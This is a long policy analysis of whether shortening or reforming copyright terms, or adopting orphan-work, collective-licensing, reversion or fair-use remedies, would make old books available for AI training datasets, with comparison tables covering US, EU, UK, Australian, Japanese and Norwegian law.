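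A $1 fee works well for orphaned books. It would probably release fewer out-of-print books with known owners than its sponsors expected, because AI companies now pay for text. If a training licence might bring the owner $2,500, paying $1 makes sense even when the chance of a deal is one in 2,000. A publisher could keep 100,000 forgotten titles under copyright for $100,000. A $100 fee would make publishers choose which titles to keep under copyright, but the author's daughter in the earlier examples, who owns one novel, would have to pay it too.

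Landes and Posner would let owners renew their copyrights as often as they liked. Owners would re-register in a central registry every 10 or 25 years, and report each sale of the copyright and each change of address. Landes and Posner compare this to a land registry, and argue that owners are hard to trace because nobody has to register, not because copyright lasts so long. They estimate that the average copyright stays valuable for only about 15 years, so a right to renew forever might still enlarge the public domain. They also discuss a capped version, with an initial term of 20 years and up to six 10-year renewals.

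Their scheme would suit a dataset builder well, since a quick search would show which books were free to use and whom to ask about the others. But a few famous works might never go out of copyright. They describe the scheme for works created after it begins, so today's orphans would stay unavailable unless Congress extended it to older books.

Maria Pallante, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, made a more modest suggestion in 2013. Owners would have to register to keep the last 20 years of the term, and unregistered works would enter the public domain 20 years earlier. Techdirt's *Copyright Maximalists Throw In The Towel On Term Extension* called even this small change astounding, given her record of favouring copyright owners. If the same rule covered older books, an orphaned 1970 novel would enter the public domain at the end of 2045 instead of 2065.

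Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Copyright Clause Restoration Act in May 2022. It would have brought back a 28-year term with one 28-year renewal. LegiScan's *US SB4178* (2022) lists a companion bill that went to the House Judiciary Committee that June. According to *Don't Say Copyright*, a post on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, Hawley mainly wanted to punish Disney, and his shorter term would have applied mostly to works created after the bill passed. The only existing works it would have covered were those of certain large companies, and the Stanford copyright scholar Paul Goldstein called it blatantly unconstitutional. If Congress had passed it at once, the first new books would have come out of copyright in 2051.

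The table assumes that each design covers the book in question.

| Design | Orphan | Out-of-print book with a known owner | Book still selling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat 28-year term | Free after 28 years | Free after 28 years | Free after 28 years |
| 28 years plus a 28-year renewal (Hawley's bill, mostly for new works) | Free after 28 years | Free after 28 years unless the owner renews | Free after 56 years |
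| $1 fee after 50 years | Free after 50 years | Free after 50 years unless the owner pays | Keeps the present term |
| Unlimited renewal | Free after the first term | Free when the owner stops renewing | Protected for as long as the owner renews |
| Registration for the last 20 years | Free 50 years after the author's death | Free at the same point unless the owner registers | Keeps the present term |
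| 20-year term for machine training only | Open to developers after 20 years | Open to developers after 20 years | Open to developers after 20 years, but closed to rival publishers |

### A shorter term for training alone

Under the design in the last row, developers could copy a book for training after a set period, such as 20 years, and share the scans with one another. The owner would keep the sole right to sell the book to readers and to license films and sequels. A writer like Lee Child would lose only the fees that AI companies might have paid.

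The permission to share scans matters most. If Judge Alsup was right about fair use, a US developer can already train on a book in private, and a training-only term that didn't allow sharing would add little except legal certainty. But anyone who can download a file for training can also read it. The holder of the scans would therefore have to vet recipients and forbid other uses by contract, so developers would get a restricted archive instead of an open dataset.

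Anna's Archive, a pirate library, proposed something similar in January 2025. It said that Chinese developers had trained on its collection, and it recommended cutting copyright to about 20 years, the length of a patent. Failing that, it wanted an exception that would let AI companies, libraries and archives copy and distribute texts in bulk but keep sharing between individuals illegal. The site has an interest in a 20-year term, which would make much of its own collection lawful.

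Developers might have reason to oppose a training-only term. If a statute allows training on books over 20 years old, a court may infer that training on newer ones needs permission. Participants at a June 2026 conference raised a similar worry about existing exceptions, according to the notes in *Promoting Progress*. In a lawsuit over the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books, copyright owners argued that the special exception for libraries left no need for fair use. That exception contains a clause preserving fair use, and a training-only term would need one too.

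### What the treaties require

The Berne Convention originally allowed formalities. The 1886 text, reprinted in WIPO's *Berne Convention*, protected a foreign author only if the author had met the formalities of the work's home country, and for no longer than that country's own term. Member countries banned formalities in 1908 and made a term of life plus 50 years compulsory in 1948. The US, which still relied on notice and renewal, joined only in 1989.

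The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, which took effect in 1995, adopted most of Berne's rules and made them enforceable in trade disputes. The table lists the articles that matter for a shorter US term.

| Article | Rule | Effect on a shorter US term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Berne 5(1) | Foreign works get the rights that local works get, plus the convention's minimum rights | A French book must do at least as well as an American one |
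| Berne 5(2) | Protection may not depend on any formality | The US may not require a fee, registration or renewal for a foreign book |
| Berne 5(3) | Domestic law governs protection in the work's country of origin | Congress may set any term for American books |
| Berne 7(1) | Copyright lasts at least until 50 years after the author's death | A 28-year or 56-year term is usually too short for a foreign book |
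| Berne 7(8) | A country may stop protecting a foreign work when copyright ends in its country of origin | American authors could lose protection abroad as well |
| Berne 9(2) | Exceptions must be limited to special cases and must not unreasonably harm owners | A training-only term would have to meet this test for foreign books |
| TRIPS 9 | Members must follow Articles 1 to 21 of Berne, except on moral rights | Leaving Berne would not remove its limits |
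| TRIPS 12 | A term not based on the author's life must last at least 50 years from publication | Foreign works by company staff keep 50 years |
| TRIPS 13 | Repeats the Berne test for exceptions and applies it to all the owner's rights | A foreign government could challenge a broad training exception |

Samuelson writes that Congress could shorten the term for works that employees create as part of their jobs "without intruding on Berne at all". Her remark leaves out a limit, shown in the second-to-last row of the table, but this limit affects few books other than reference works and some textbooks.

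Pallante tries to keep the plan within these rules by applying its formality only to the 20 years beyond Berne's minimum. That may not be enough for foreign books, because Article 5(2)'s ban on formalities can also cover rights that a country grants beyond the minimum. Samuelson notes that scholars increasingly see some flexibility in the ban and suggests revising it now that registration is easy. But a revision would need a unanimous vote, so a single country could block it. A later treaty, WIPO (1996), also includes the ban because it applies Articles 2 to 6 of Berne to its members.

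Governments could use tax law to encourage shorter terms without breaching the treaties. Samuelson mentions a proposal by the law professor Edward Lee to give authors a tax benefit if they shorten their own copyrights or release works under open licences. Berne does not stop authors from giving up rights. This could work for the daughter who owns the 1970 novel, but nobody would claim the benefit for an orphaned work.

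A country can also break the rules and accept the consequences. In 2000 a WTO panel found that the US violated TRIPS by letting many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. Congress never changed the law, and the US paid about $3.3 million to cover three years of European losses. Cutting the term for all foreign books would be a much larger breach and would invite retaliation against American films, music and software, which earn far more abroad than old books do.

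### Life plus 70 in trade agreements and EU law

Several trade agreements require longer terms than Berne. The agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada requires life plus 70, or at least 75 years from publication when the term is not based on the author's life. Canada kept life plus 50 until the end of 2022, when it extended its term without reviving expired copyrights. As a result, no more works with terms based on the author's life will enter the public domain there until 2043. US agreements with Australia and South Korea also require life plus 70.

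These agreements matter most for the moderate proposals. A return to life plus 50 would satisfy Berne and TRIPS, but the US would still have to give authors from its partner countries life plus 70 unless it renegotiated the agreements.

The EU's 2006 directive fixes the term at life plus 70 for local authors too. Norway is outside the EU but follows the same directive through the European Economic Area, so the Norwegian parliament alone could not give the National Library in Oslo a shorter term. Britain has left the EU, but its 2020 trade agreement with the EU also commits it to life plus 70.

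### Cutting the term only for American books

The Berne Convention mainly protects authors outside their work's country of origin. Article 5(3), unchanged since the 1967 *Berne Convention Stockholm* text, leaves protection in the country of origin to that country's own law. TRIPS similarly requires each member to protect the nationals of other members. Congress could therefore shorten the term for American books to 28 years, or require their owners to renew the copyright, while keeping the present term for foreign books.

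The US already treats American and foreign works differently in a smaller matter. When it joined the Berne Convention, Congress exempted foreign works from the rule that owners must register before suing. Lofgren and Doolittle likewise limited their $1 fee to American works.

Under Berne, a book's country of origin depends mainly on where it was first published. If publishers issue it in several member countries within 30 days, the country of origin is the one with the shortest term. A short US term could therefore make the US the country of origin for many British novels. An American publisher could make Canada the country of origin by issuing a book in Toronto and waiting 31 days before selling it in New York. The table applies a retroactive 28-year term to American books only.

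| Book | Could a library share the scan in the US? |
| --- | --- |
| A 1970 American novel, first published in New York | Yes |
| A 1970 British novel, first published in London, with a New York edition in 1971 | No, not until the end of 2065 |
| A 1995 British novel, published in both cities in the same week | Perhaps; lawyers could dispute whether a later cut changes the country of origin |
| A 1970 American translation of a French novel from 1965 | No, because the French original is still under copyright |

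Older American books raise another difficulty. Before 1989, US publishers often released a book in Canada and the United States at the same time to gain Berne protection, so their successors could argue that Canada is the country of origin.

A dataset builder would have to work this out volume by volume. A library catalogue usually gives the place of publication of the copy on the shelf, which may be a later edition. If about a third of the books in HathiTrust are American, as Wilkin's figures imply, a 28-year term for them alone would release roughly 1.5 million volumes instead of 5.7 million. A 56-year term would release about 0.4 million instead of 2.0 million. Nearly all the new text would be in English, with almost none in the smaller languages that stand to gain most from open books.

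Sharing the dataset abroad would bring back some of the restrictions. Most European countries would stop protecting an American book when its US copyright ended, but Germany would keep protecting it, because an 1892 treaty with the US gives American works the full German term.

The political problem is that American authors would get less protection in their own country than foreign authors. Congress lengthened the term in 1998 partly to secure American writers' protection in Europe, and a bill that deliberately reduced it would be hard to defend.

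### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The Constitution lets Congress grant copyright for "limited Times" in order to promote the progress of science. In *Eldred*, the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued against the 1998 extension of copyright terms. He said that extra years for existing books gave the public nothing in return, and that the Court should examine the extension strictly because copyright restricts speech. Samuelson recounts that the Court rejected both arguments and asked only whether Congress had a rational basis for the extension. By that standard, Congress could easily justify a shorter term for future books.

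*Golan v. Holder* (2012) concerned the 1994 statute that restored copyright in foreign works. Lawrence Golan, a conductor, and other performers and teachers had used works by composers such as Prokofiev and Shostakovich for free until the statute required them to pay. The Court held, six to two, that Congress may remove works from the public domain, and that nobody owns a work merely because its copyright has expired. Notes from another anniversary conference, *Commemorating 50 Years of the Copyright Act, part 2* (2026), call the restoration "a radical change".

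*Golan* makes it less certain that books freed by a shorter term would stay in the public domain. A later Congress could lengthen the term again and restore copyright in those books. The 1994 statute gave people already using a restored work a year's grace after the owner notified them, but a grace period would not help much with an open dataset. Even if its publisher took the files down, thousands of people might already have copied them and trained models on them.

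### Whether a retroactive cut takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. No court has decided whether shortening the copyright term of books already published would count as a taking. The amount at stake per book could range from a few hundred dollars for a slow seller to $141,000 for the steady seller in the earlier example.

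The argument for compensation is fairly strong. The Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property under this clause and has suggested the same of patents. People buy, inherit and borrow against copyrights at prices that depend on how many years remain. Even Justice Stevens, who opposed the extension in his *Eldred* dissent, wrote there that it would be unfair to shorten a patent's term after granting it, and that Congress presumably could not do so without paying.

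Opponents reply that copyright exists only because a statute creates it. Lessig Wiki's *Against perpetual copyright* argues that the public has a natural freedom to print and speak, and gives up part of it for a time to encourage authors. On this view, the public confiscates nothing when a copyright expires, because it is only getting its own freedom back. This is a good answer to anyone who wants copyright to last forever, but a weaker one to an author whom Congress promised a particular number of years, because governments often have to honour rights they created.

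Congress has cut existing copyrights once. Landes and Posner note that state law used to protect unpublished works indefinitely. The 1976 Act replaced that protection with the ordinary federal term but guaranteed at least 25 more years, through the end of 2002. The House committee reasoned that Congress could take away the old right if it gave owners a reasonable period of protection in exchange. This suggests that a phased cut would be safer than a sudden one.

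A cut would also be easier to defend if it took back only the years that Congress added after publication. When the 1970 novel came out, its author could expect at most 56 years of copyright, so a 56-year term would end it on the original date, 31 December 2026. Anyone who later bought the copyright might have paid for the extra years, but the author did not rely on them when writing the book. A 28-year term for a 1995 book would take back years the author was promised at publication, because the term in 1995 was already the author's life plus 50 years.

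A renewal requirement would be safer still. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana law that ended rights to underground minerals after 20 years without use, unless the owner filed a short claim. Owners of long-unused rights had two years to file after the law passed. The Court held that the state owed them nothing because they lost their rights through their own neglect. Congress could require the owner of an old book to register within a few years or lose the copyright, and courts might well reason the same way. Orphaned and abandoned books would then be released mostly without compensation, with little risk that the government would have to pay for the bestsellers.

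### The politics in late 2026

Very few advocates connect the length of copyright with AI training. The clearest example is Anna's Archive, whose support would do little to win votes in Congress. Amanda Levendowski's 2018 argument about biased training data came close, but she proposed fair use as the remedy. Most other support for shorter terms predates chatbots or rests on other grounds. The advocacy group Public Knowledge (2014) asked Congress to return the term to life plus 50 years to enrich the public domain. A few years later, an Authors Guild spokeswoman said the Guild would "likely support" the same change if it were politically feasible, Techdirt reported. The film and music industry associations said at the time that they were not seeking a longer term.

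*Zombie Copyright* (Lessig, 2026) calls the 1976 Act "an accidental disaster" for creators and culture. It appeared on 19 October 2026, fifty years after the Act became law. Lessig argues that Congress made protection automatic when copyright mostly concerned businesses, and that computers then led everyone to make copies. Protection that an owner once had to claim now covers every snapshot and email. This argument supports registration and renewal more directly than it supports a flat cut in the number of years.

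Other groups that usually want looser copyright are now trying to protect fair use. *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026) sets out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's case against changing the law because of AI. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), writing for Public Knowledge and Creative Commons in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, worry that publishers are blocking access to websites and that technology firms are locking up data through exclusive deals. These groups have reason to be cautious, because a bill that reopened the Copyright Act to shorten the term could end up restricting training as well, and publishers have more lobbyists than libraries do.

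Congress is considering changes other than a shorter term. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) describes the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners inspect training records, and three other proposals that would create liability for training on some or all copyrighted material. In March the White House asked Congress to leave fair use to the courts and to consider letting owners negotiate licences collectively. The options Giella lists for 2027 include compulsory licences and opt-outs, but no change to the term. Participants in *Promoting Progress* doubted that Congress would overhaul copyright soon, and one complained that AI was crowding out every other copyright topic.

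In June 2026, the House passed a bill that could affect a future renewal scheme. According to Techdirt's *copyright office*, it would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the U.S. Copyright Office and let the president appoint the Office's head. The Office keeps the registration records and advises Congress on copyright, so its leadership would matter a good deal to any plan that depends on registration.

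European governments have mostly argued about opt-outs, transparency and payment. *How to Update EU and US Copyright Regimes* (Schiffrin, Carlini and Menéndez, 2026) mentions several proposals for levies on AI firms to pay authors. No bill to shorten the general term for books appears to be under consideration in the UK or the EU. In the UK, Rishi Sunak's director of strategy even proposed extending copyright for composers such as Vaughan Williams and Britten and giving the income to charity.

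## Remedies that leave the term as it is

Lawmakers, courts and libraries have tried many ways to make old books available while they are still in copyright. Each remedy can be judged by whether it covers orphaned books, covers out-of-print books with known owners, lets companies train AI on the books, and lets the holder of the scans share them. A retroactive 28-year term would do all four, as far as copyright is concerned. No other remedy does as well on all four, but several would be much easier to adopt.

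### Searching first, one book at a time

The EU's 2012 directive on orphan works lets public libraries, museums, archives and similar bodies put an orphan online once a recorded search for its owner has failed. The work then counts as an orphan in every member state. An owner who turns up later can end this status and claim compensation.

Few institutions have used the directive. The European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022) counts 7,597 works in the official register in October 2022, of which 1,469 were embedded in other works, as a photograph may be in a book. Even if all the other 6,128 entries were books, the register would cover only about 0.2% of the nearly three million orphan books that Anna Vuopala estimates exist. The register was larger before Brexit, when British institutions supplied 61% of the entries.

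Libraries say the main obstacle is the search for a work's owner. Each country has a list of sources to consult, from 25 in Finland to 229 in Germany, and some countries require a searcher to check every one. Libraries also worry about having to compensate owners who come forward, but of 40 organisations that answered a survey question about this, 85% said that owners never or rarely ended a work's orphan status. This may mean that the searches were thorough or that owners never heard about the use, but in either case libraries are doing a lot of work to protect very few owners.

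The directive allows copying for purposes such as digitisation, cataloguing and preservation, and doesn't mention AI training. But a company that can lawfully read an orphan work on a library's website may be able to mine it under the EU's 2019 exception. The main obstacle is that few orphan works are online.

Britain's Intellectual Property Office instead sells licences for orphan works. Since 2014 it has offered them to anyone who has searched for the owner, including businesses, and it holds the fee in case the owner appears. By 2018 it had licensed fewer than a thousand works. Each licence lasts up to seven years and covers only the UK, so it can't authorise a dataset that people download worldwide.

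Australia's new scheme limits what a copyright owner can claim from someone who searched for them first, rather than licensing the use. The law received royal assent on 1 April 2026, according to Mallesons' *Opening the archives* (2026), and took effect the next day, according to Wikimedia Australia (2026). A user must search within a reasonable time before the use, keep a record of the search, and display a clear notice that the owner could not be found. The Parliamentary Library's *Copyright Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) explains that if the owner then sues, the court cannot award damages, but it can order reasonable payment for past use and either set terms for further use or forbid it.

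Anyone may use the scheme, even commercially, though commercial use calls for a more careful search. The Australian government did not intend it for training large models. The National Law Review quotes an official description of the conditions as too "administratively burdensome, time consuming and impractical" for that purpose. Bird & Bird's *Australia Moves to Introduce Orphan Works Copyright Scheme* points out that a developer would need a separate search and notice for each of millions of works, and might still have to pay any owner who appeared. Cornell's searches cost about $146 a title, which suggests that this assessment is right.

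### The American bills of 2006 and 2008

The Australian law closely resembles two bills that failed in the US. Under American law, the owner of a registered work can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 for a wilful infringement without proving loss. The bills would have limited the owner of an orphan work to reasonable compensation if the user had searched diligently for the owner and credited the author where possible. A library or other non-profit user that stopped promptly when asked would usually have owed nothing.

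The full House never voted on the 2006 bill. The Senate passed its 2008 bill unanimously that September, but the House did not vote on its own version, which also required users to file a notice with the Copyright Office before using an orphaned work. Congress was running out of time and occupied with the financial crisis.

Photographers, illustrators and textile designers led the opposition. Pictures often lose their credits as people copy them online, so a diligent search could fail to find a photographer who was still working and easy to reach. This objection was serious for images but much weaker for books, which nearly always have a title page. A bill limited to books might have met less resistance.

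The proposed orphan works law would still have done little for a large dataset, because it kept the requirement to search for each work's copyright owner. The Copyright Office recommended a similar law in 2015, but by then courts had approved the scanning by Google and HathiTrust, and some library groups preferred to rely on fair use.

### Japan's licence for owners who do not answer

None of these orphan schemes helps when the owner is known but doesn't answer letters. If the daughter who owns the rights to the 1970 novel in the earlier examples never replies, a library can't use any of them for her book. Japan's newest scheme covers such cases.

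Japan already had a compulsory licence for works whose owners could not be found. A 2023 amendment added a second one for works whose owners have not made their wishes clear. Japan Copyright Office's *Regarding the Act Partially Amending the Copyright Act* (2024) sets out the conditions. The work must already be public, no collecting society may manage it, and the owner must not have published the information a user would need to ask permission. If the user takes the prescribed steps and still cannot learn what the owner wants, the government can license the use for up to three years at a time. The user deposits roughly the normal royalty. An owner who comes forward can have the licence revoked and collect the money.

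The scheme opened in spring 2026. CRIC, which handles the deposits, gives payment instructions dated 30 April in *補償金・担保金のお支払い手続きについて* (2026). It is too early to say how many people will use the scheme.

Publishers can quite easily keep books out of Japan's licensing scheme for unmanaged works. Higuchi (樋口 2026), in *未管理著作物裁定制度と分野横断権利情報検索システムについて*, a briefing from the Japanese book publishers' association, suggests that a publisher post a notice on its website naming itself as the contact for everything it has issued. One such notice might remove a whole backlist from the scheme, including titles the publisher forgot decades ago. A library would at least know whom to ask, but the publisher would have no duty to agree.

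Japan's new licence is mostly unnecessary for AI training, because Japanese law already has an exception for data mining. Tarkowski and colleagues note that this exception covers commercial use and, unlike the EU's, has no opt-out. The licence could be useful for sharing scans, but a library would have to apply for each book, and nobody can recall a dataset from thousands of computers when the licence expires after three years.

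### Licences that cover everyone who does not object

Norway avoids the search for copyright owners by using an extended collective licence. Its National Library pays a collecting society, Kopinor, for the right to put Norwegian books online. Kopinor represents only some of the owners, but Norwegian law extends the agreement to the rest unless they opt out. The 2012 agreement covered about 250,000 books published up to 2000, and the parties later added more recent years.

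Anyone in Norway can read these books on a screen, whether the copyright owner is missing or just unreachable. This gives readers nearly everything a shorter term would, but it helps AI developers very little, because users cannot download the in-copyright books and the agreement was made for reading. A similar agreement could permit training, but the price and the opt-outs would be different.

A 2012 French law had the national library publish lists of out-of-print books from before 2001. Authors had six months to object, after which a collecting society could license new ebook editions. Two writers, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the scheme, and in November 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour. The court accepted that an author's consent could be implicit, but only if each author actually learned of the planned use and how to stop it, which a public list did not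 guarantee. Authors also had to be able to withdraw a book later without the publisher's agreement.

This ruling requires authors to be informed personally, so a French-style scheme could not work for orphans, whose authors cannot be found. The EU had to change the underlying law, which it did in its 2019 directive. A library that wants to share an out-of-commerce work first seeks a licence from a collecting society that represents enough owners of that kind of work. If no such society exists, a legal exception lets the library put the work on a non-commercial website. In both cases the library must list the work in a public register six months beforehand, and owners can opt out at any time.

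Institutions have registered 2.7 million out-of-commerce works of all kinds, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Out-of-commerce regime does not solve access to 20th century heritage*. That is about 350 times as many as under the orphan directive. Only 394 owners had opted out of registered works, and another six had withdrawn everything they owned. Many owners may not know about the register, but these figures don't suggest widespread objection.

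Most of Europe has hardly taken part, however. Slovakia, the Netherlands and Czechia account for 92% of the registered works, and 11 member states have registered none. If a representative society exists, a library can't use the exception, even if the society refuses a licence or offers impossible terms. Some negotiations have taken four years, and the collecting society has no deadline and little to gain from agreeing. Wolters Kluwer proposes that libraries be allowed to use the exception whenever no suitable licence is on offer, which would remove the problem without changing the copyright term.

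Where societies do agree, the licences are cheap. Those in the three leading countries cost about €1.2 million a year in total. About a third of all registrations need no licence because they fall under the exception, so the cost is between €0.50 and €0.75 per licensed work per year. By comparison, Carnegie Mellon's librarians spent about $200 on each permission in their first study. But the European licences allow only non-commercial display, and Tarkowski and colleagues conclude that this limit makes the rules of little use for a shared collection of training text.

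### The Google Books settlement

The US came close to a much larger scheme of this kind through a lawsuit. Authors and publishers sued Google in 2005 for scanning library books. In 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement, which they revised the next year. Google would pay $125 million and could sell online access to whole out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected. A new registry would distribute 63% of the revenue to the owners and look for those who were missing.

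Both sides justified this by the cost of getting permission. Tarkowski and colleagues recount that the Authors Guild and the publishers' association argued that most of the books were not true orphans, but that identifying the rightsholders and agreeing a price would still cost too much. The settlement would also have created a research corpus of scans that scholars could analyse by computer without reading them, an early version of what universities now want for AI.

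Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. He wrote that the lawsuit concerned scanning and short snippets, whereas the settlement would have let Google sell entire books. He thought that Congress, not private companies, should decide who may use orphaned books and on what terms. He also doubted that the authors who had brought the case could represent other copyright owners. Many academics wanted their books to be free, foreign authors had objected in large numbers, and about 6,800 owners had opted out.

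Chin's other main concern was that Google would gain "a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works", because a rival could get the same rights only by scanning millions of books without permission and hoping for a similar lawsuit. He suggested that the parties could answer many of the objections by including only owners who opted in, but this would have excluded orphan works.

A statute could have met most of these objections by offering the same licence to every company. In 2015 the Copyright Office proposed a pilot of extended collective licensing limited to non-profit education and research, but two years later it told Congress that too few of the interested groups agreed on the details. Chin's worry about monopoly has since proved well founded in one respect, since Google still has its 40 million scans and no competitor has a comparable collection from libraries.

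### Returning rights to authors

Some authors would make their out-of-print books available, but the rights belong to publishers who have little interest in using them. Reversion returns those rights to the author. Many publishing contracts provide for this when a book goes out of print, and US law also lets authors reclaim their rights after a set period, even if they agreed not to. For contracts made since 1978, authors can generally do so 35 years after publication. For older books, the main opportunity comes after 56 years.

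The 1970 novel reaches that point in 2026. If its original publisher still holds the rights, the author's daughter now has a five-year window to take them back, provided she gives at least two years' notice. A notice sent this month could take effect in December 2028. She would regain only the US rights, and could then reissue the book, license it to an AI company, or release it for anyone to use.

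The best evidence on whether returning rights to authors brings books back into print comes from Heald's *Copyright Reversion to Authors (and the Rosetta Effect)* (2017), which compares books eligible for reversion with books that the original publisher still controlled. Its three samples contained 800 books by bestselling authors who died between 1973 and 1999, 689 books from selected years between 1956 and 1986, and 464 books that the New York Times reviewed between 1978 and 1984. Both statutory reversion rights significantly increased the chance that important classes of books were in print, and the 35-year right seemed to have the stronger effect.

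The *Rosetta Books* ruling on ebook rights had a larger effect than either, probably in part because authors did not have to send a notice or wait for a window to open. An automatic reversion right might therefore work better than the present one. Heald argues that reversion is also compatible with the Berne Convention, which makes it much easier to adopt than a shorter term.

These samples lean towards successful authors and reviewed books, whose owners are more likely to know their rights and to find a publisher. Reversion doesn't help with orphan works, because nobody is there to claim them. When someone does reclaim a book, that person decides whether to give a dataset builder permission, and they may care more about the book than the publisher did but may also be harder to find.

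### Letting researchers in without letting the books out

A library can also keep the scans and let people analyse them on its own computers. HathiTrust's research centre does this through "data capsules", virtual computers on its servers that let scholars process the text of in-copyright books but restrict what they can take away. A federal appeals court relied partly on HathiTrust's security when it held in 2014 that the library's copying was fair use. About 58% of the centre's collection is in copyright, including orphans, and scholars can analyse these books without anyone having to look for the owners.

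In 2024 Tarkowski and colleagues described a "books data commons" designed for training language models, which the capsules were not. Its managers could approve users and uses, charge large companies more than universities, and pay part of the income into a fund for writers. Copyright owners could opt out, but most probably would not, because nobody actively manages most in-copyright books. A model would lose little if the famous authors withdrew. In the US the commons would rely on fair use, which is risky because damages could run into billions of dollars if a court found the safeguards inadequate.

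Google's contracts with libraries also limit how the scans can be used. The proposal considers a law that would remove these limits, or even force holders of scans to share them. Either measure could help developers more than many years of copyright expirations, because it would also open up scans of books already in the public domain.

Authors Alliance and Northeastern University took up a similar idea in their Public Interest Corpus project, which ran workshops with authors, publishers, libraries and technologists from 2024. Cohen (2026) writes in *A Major New Grant for a Library-Led Approach to AI and Books* that HathiTrust emerged from this planning as the best foundation for the next stage, with its scans, computers and more than 200 member libraries.

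That next stage is Transparent Books, a five-year, $5 million project announced in August 2026. Vautour reports that it will improve HathiTrust's catalogue data and text quality, build an interactive search, and supply text and page images in bulk for academic and other noncommercial purposes, including creating specialised language models. The project also aims for lawful access to in-copyright books "without corporate mediation", so it may cover many of the books that an open dataset must leave out.

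This is probably the most practical remedy now under way for university researchers. It needs no new statute or treaty, and it treats a forgotten novel the same whether or not its owner can be found. But the budget is about 26 cents per volume over five years, and a start-up cannot use the service for a commercial product. It is also unclear what a university could do with a finished model. If it published the weights, a company might build a product on them, so the noncommercial limit would have to apply to the model as well as the books.

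Universities have been too hopeful about such projects before. In 2011 the University of Michigan planned to let its students and staff read HathiTrust books that its librarians had classed as orphans. The Authors Guild sued, and within days it and its supporters had traced several of the owners, including the novelist J. R. Salamanca, who was alive and had a literary agent. The university suspended the plan. A service that lets computers analyse books without showing them to readers is much safer, since it does not depend on judging correctly whether each owner can be found.

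### Relying on fair use or a wider mining exception

The Electronic Frontier Foundation would rely on fair use to govern AI training. McSherry and Noble announced on 30 October 2026 that the foundation had filed a brief in the New York litigation against OpenAI. They argue that the outcome will affect billions of people whom neither side represents, including researchers, artists and people with disabilities. A ruling focused on OpenAI could also apply to a graduate student working with a thousand scanned novels.

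Carrier and Slater (2025) argue in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* that requiring every developer to buy licences would hurt competition, because large companies could afford them and small ones could not. Google and Meta could also train on what their users post, under their terms of service. The article also argues that most authors would gain little. It divides the roughly $1 billion value of the image-generation company Stability AI by the 2 billion images in its training data, and gets 50 cents per image.

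The competition argument is strong, but the 50 cents figure is a poor guide for books, since HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 each. Fair use alone also leaves a large inequality, as the article partly concedes, because Google already has its scans and other developers must make their own. Slater also co-wrote the proposal for a books data commons, which addresses this gap.

Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences, wants to widen Europe's mining exceptions. In *Key Issues* (2026), its submission to the European Commission, it asks for a clearer and broader exception for research, a public registry of opt-outs from commercial mining, and a right to make research datasets available to the public so that others can reproduce the results.

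The last request goes further towards open datasets than any other proposal here, and it would cover both orphaned and out-of-print books. It would also be the hardest to get, because publishers would argue that releasing whole novels in a dataset breaches the Berne Convention's limits on exceptions. Lawmakers might more readily accept sharing among approved researchers, which would bring Europe close to the HathiTrust model.

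### Requiring a licence and a fee

The case for paid licensing starts from consent, since authors can refuse to let AI developers use their work and are paid if they agree. Developers get clean files and avoid lawsuits. Australia has chosen this course. Morrow (2026), in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay for the creativity*, reports that the government has ruled out any copyright exemption for AI training and wants a mandatory national framework by early 2027. The UK had favoured an exception with an opt-out, but backed away after a campaign by its creative industries.

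Licensing suits recent books from active publishers. It can also work for old books whose owners respond to requests, if the fee justifies the effort. It cannot cover orphan works, however much a developer is willing to pay. A strict licensing rule would make these works less available in the US than they are now, because companies could no longer rely on the ruling in the Anthropic case to buy and scan them.

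Price is also a problem. At HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 per title for three years, licensing the roughly 4.5 million HathiTrust titles that a 28-year term might free would cost about $22.5 billion. Most owners of forgotten books would surely accept much less, but then reaching each owner would cost more than the fee.

An extended collective licence for AI training would deal with both difficulties, since one payment would cover all owners who had not opted out. Spain's culture ministry proposed one in late 2024 and withdrew it in January 2025 after many authors objected to being included by default. Authors of books still on sale have good reason to object, but a licence limited to out-of-commerce books would affect far fewer of them, and Europe's register can already list such books and record opt-outs. Creative Commons instead suggests a levy that would support open information generally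 and give individual owners no right to payment.

### The answers compared

The table treats each remedy separately, although a country can combine them.

| Remedy | Orphans? | Out-of-print books with known owners? | Commercial AI training? | May the scans be shared? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU orphan directive (2012) | Yes, after a search for each | No | Not covered; the separate mining exception may apply | Institutions may put them online |
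| UK orphan licence | Yes, after a search for each | No | Possible in principle, one licence at a time | Only in the UK, for up to seven years |
| Australian scheme (2026) | Yes, after a search for each | No | Possible in principle, impractical in bulk | Yes, with a notice and a risk of later payment |
| US bills of 2006 and 2008 (not passed) | Yes, after a search for each | No | Possible in principle, impractical in bulk | Yes, with a risk of later payment |
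| Japan's new licence (2026) | Yes | Only if the owner's wishes remain unclear | Already allowed by a separate exception | Book by book, for three years at a time |
| EU out-of-commerce rules (2019) | Yes | Yes, unless the owner opts out | Not covered; the separate mining exception may apply | On non-commercial websites |
| Norway's library agreement | Yes | Yes, unless the owner opts out | No | For reading on screen in Norway |
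| Google Books settlement (rejected) | Yes | Yes, unless the owner opts out | No general permission | Through Google's services and a research corpus |
| Reversion | No | Yes, if the author reclaims the rights | If the author agrees | If the author agrees |
| HathiTrust's Transparent Books | Probably | Probably | No | With noncommercial users, on terms not yet settled |
| Fair use | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Alsup | Almost certainly not in an open dataset |
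| Creative Commons' wider mining exception | Yes | Yes | Partly, through research partnerships | Research datasets only |
| Individual paid licences | No | Yes, if the owner agrees | Yes | Only if the licence allows it |
| Retroactive 28-year term, for comparison | Yes, after 28 years | Yes, after 28 years | Yes | Yes, unless a contract forbids it |
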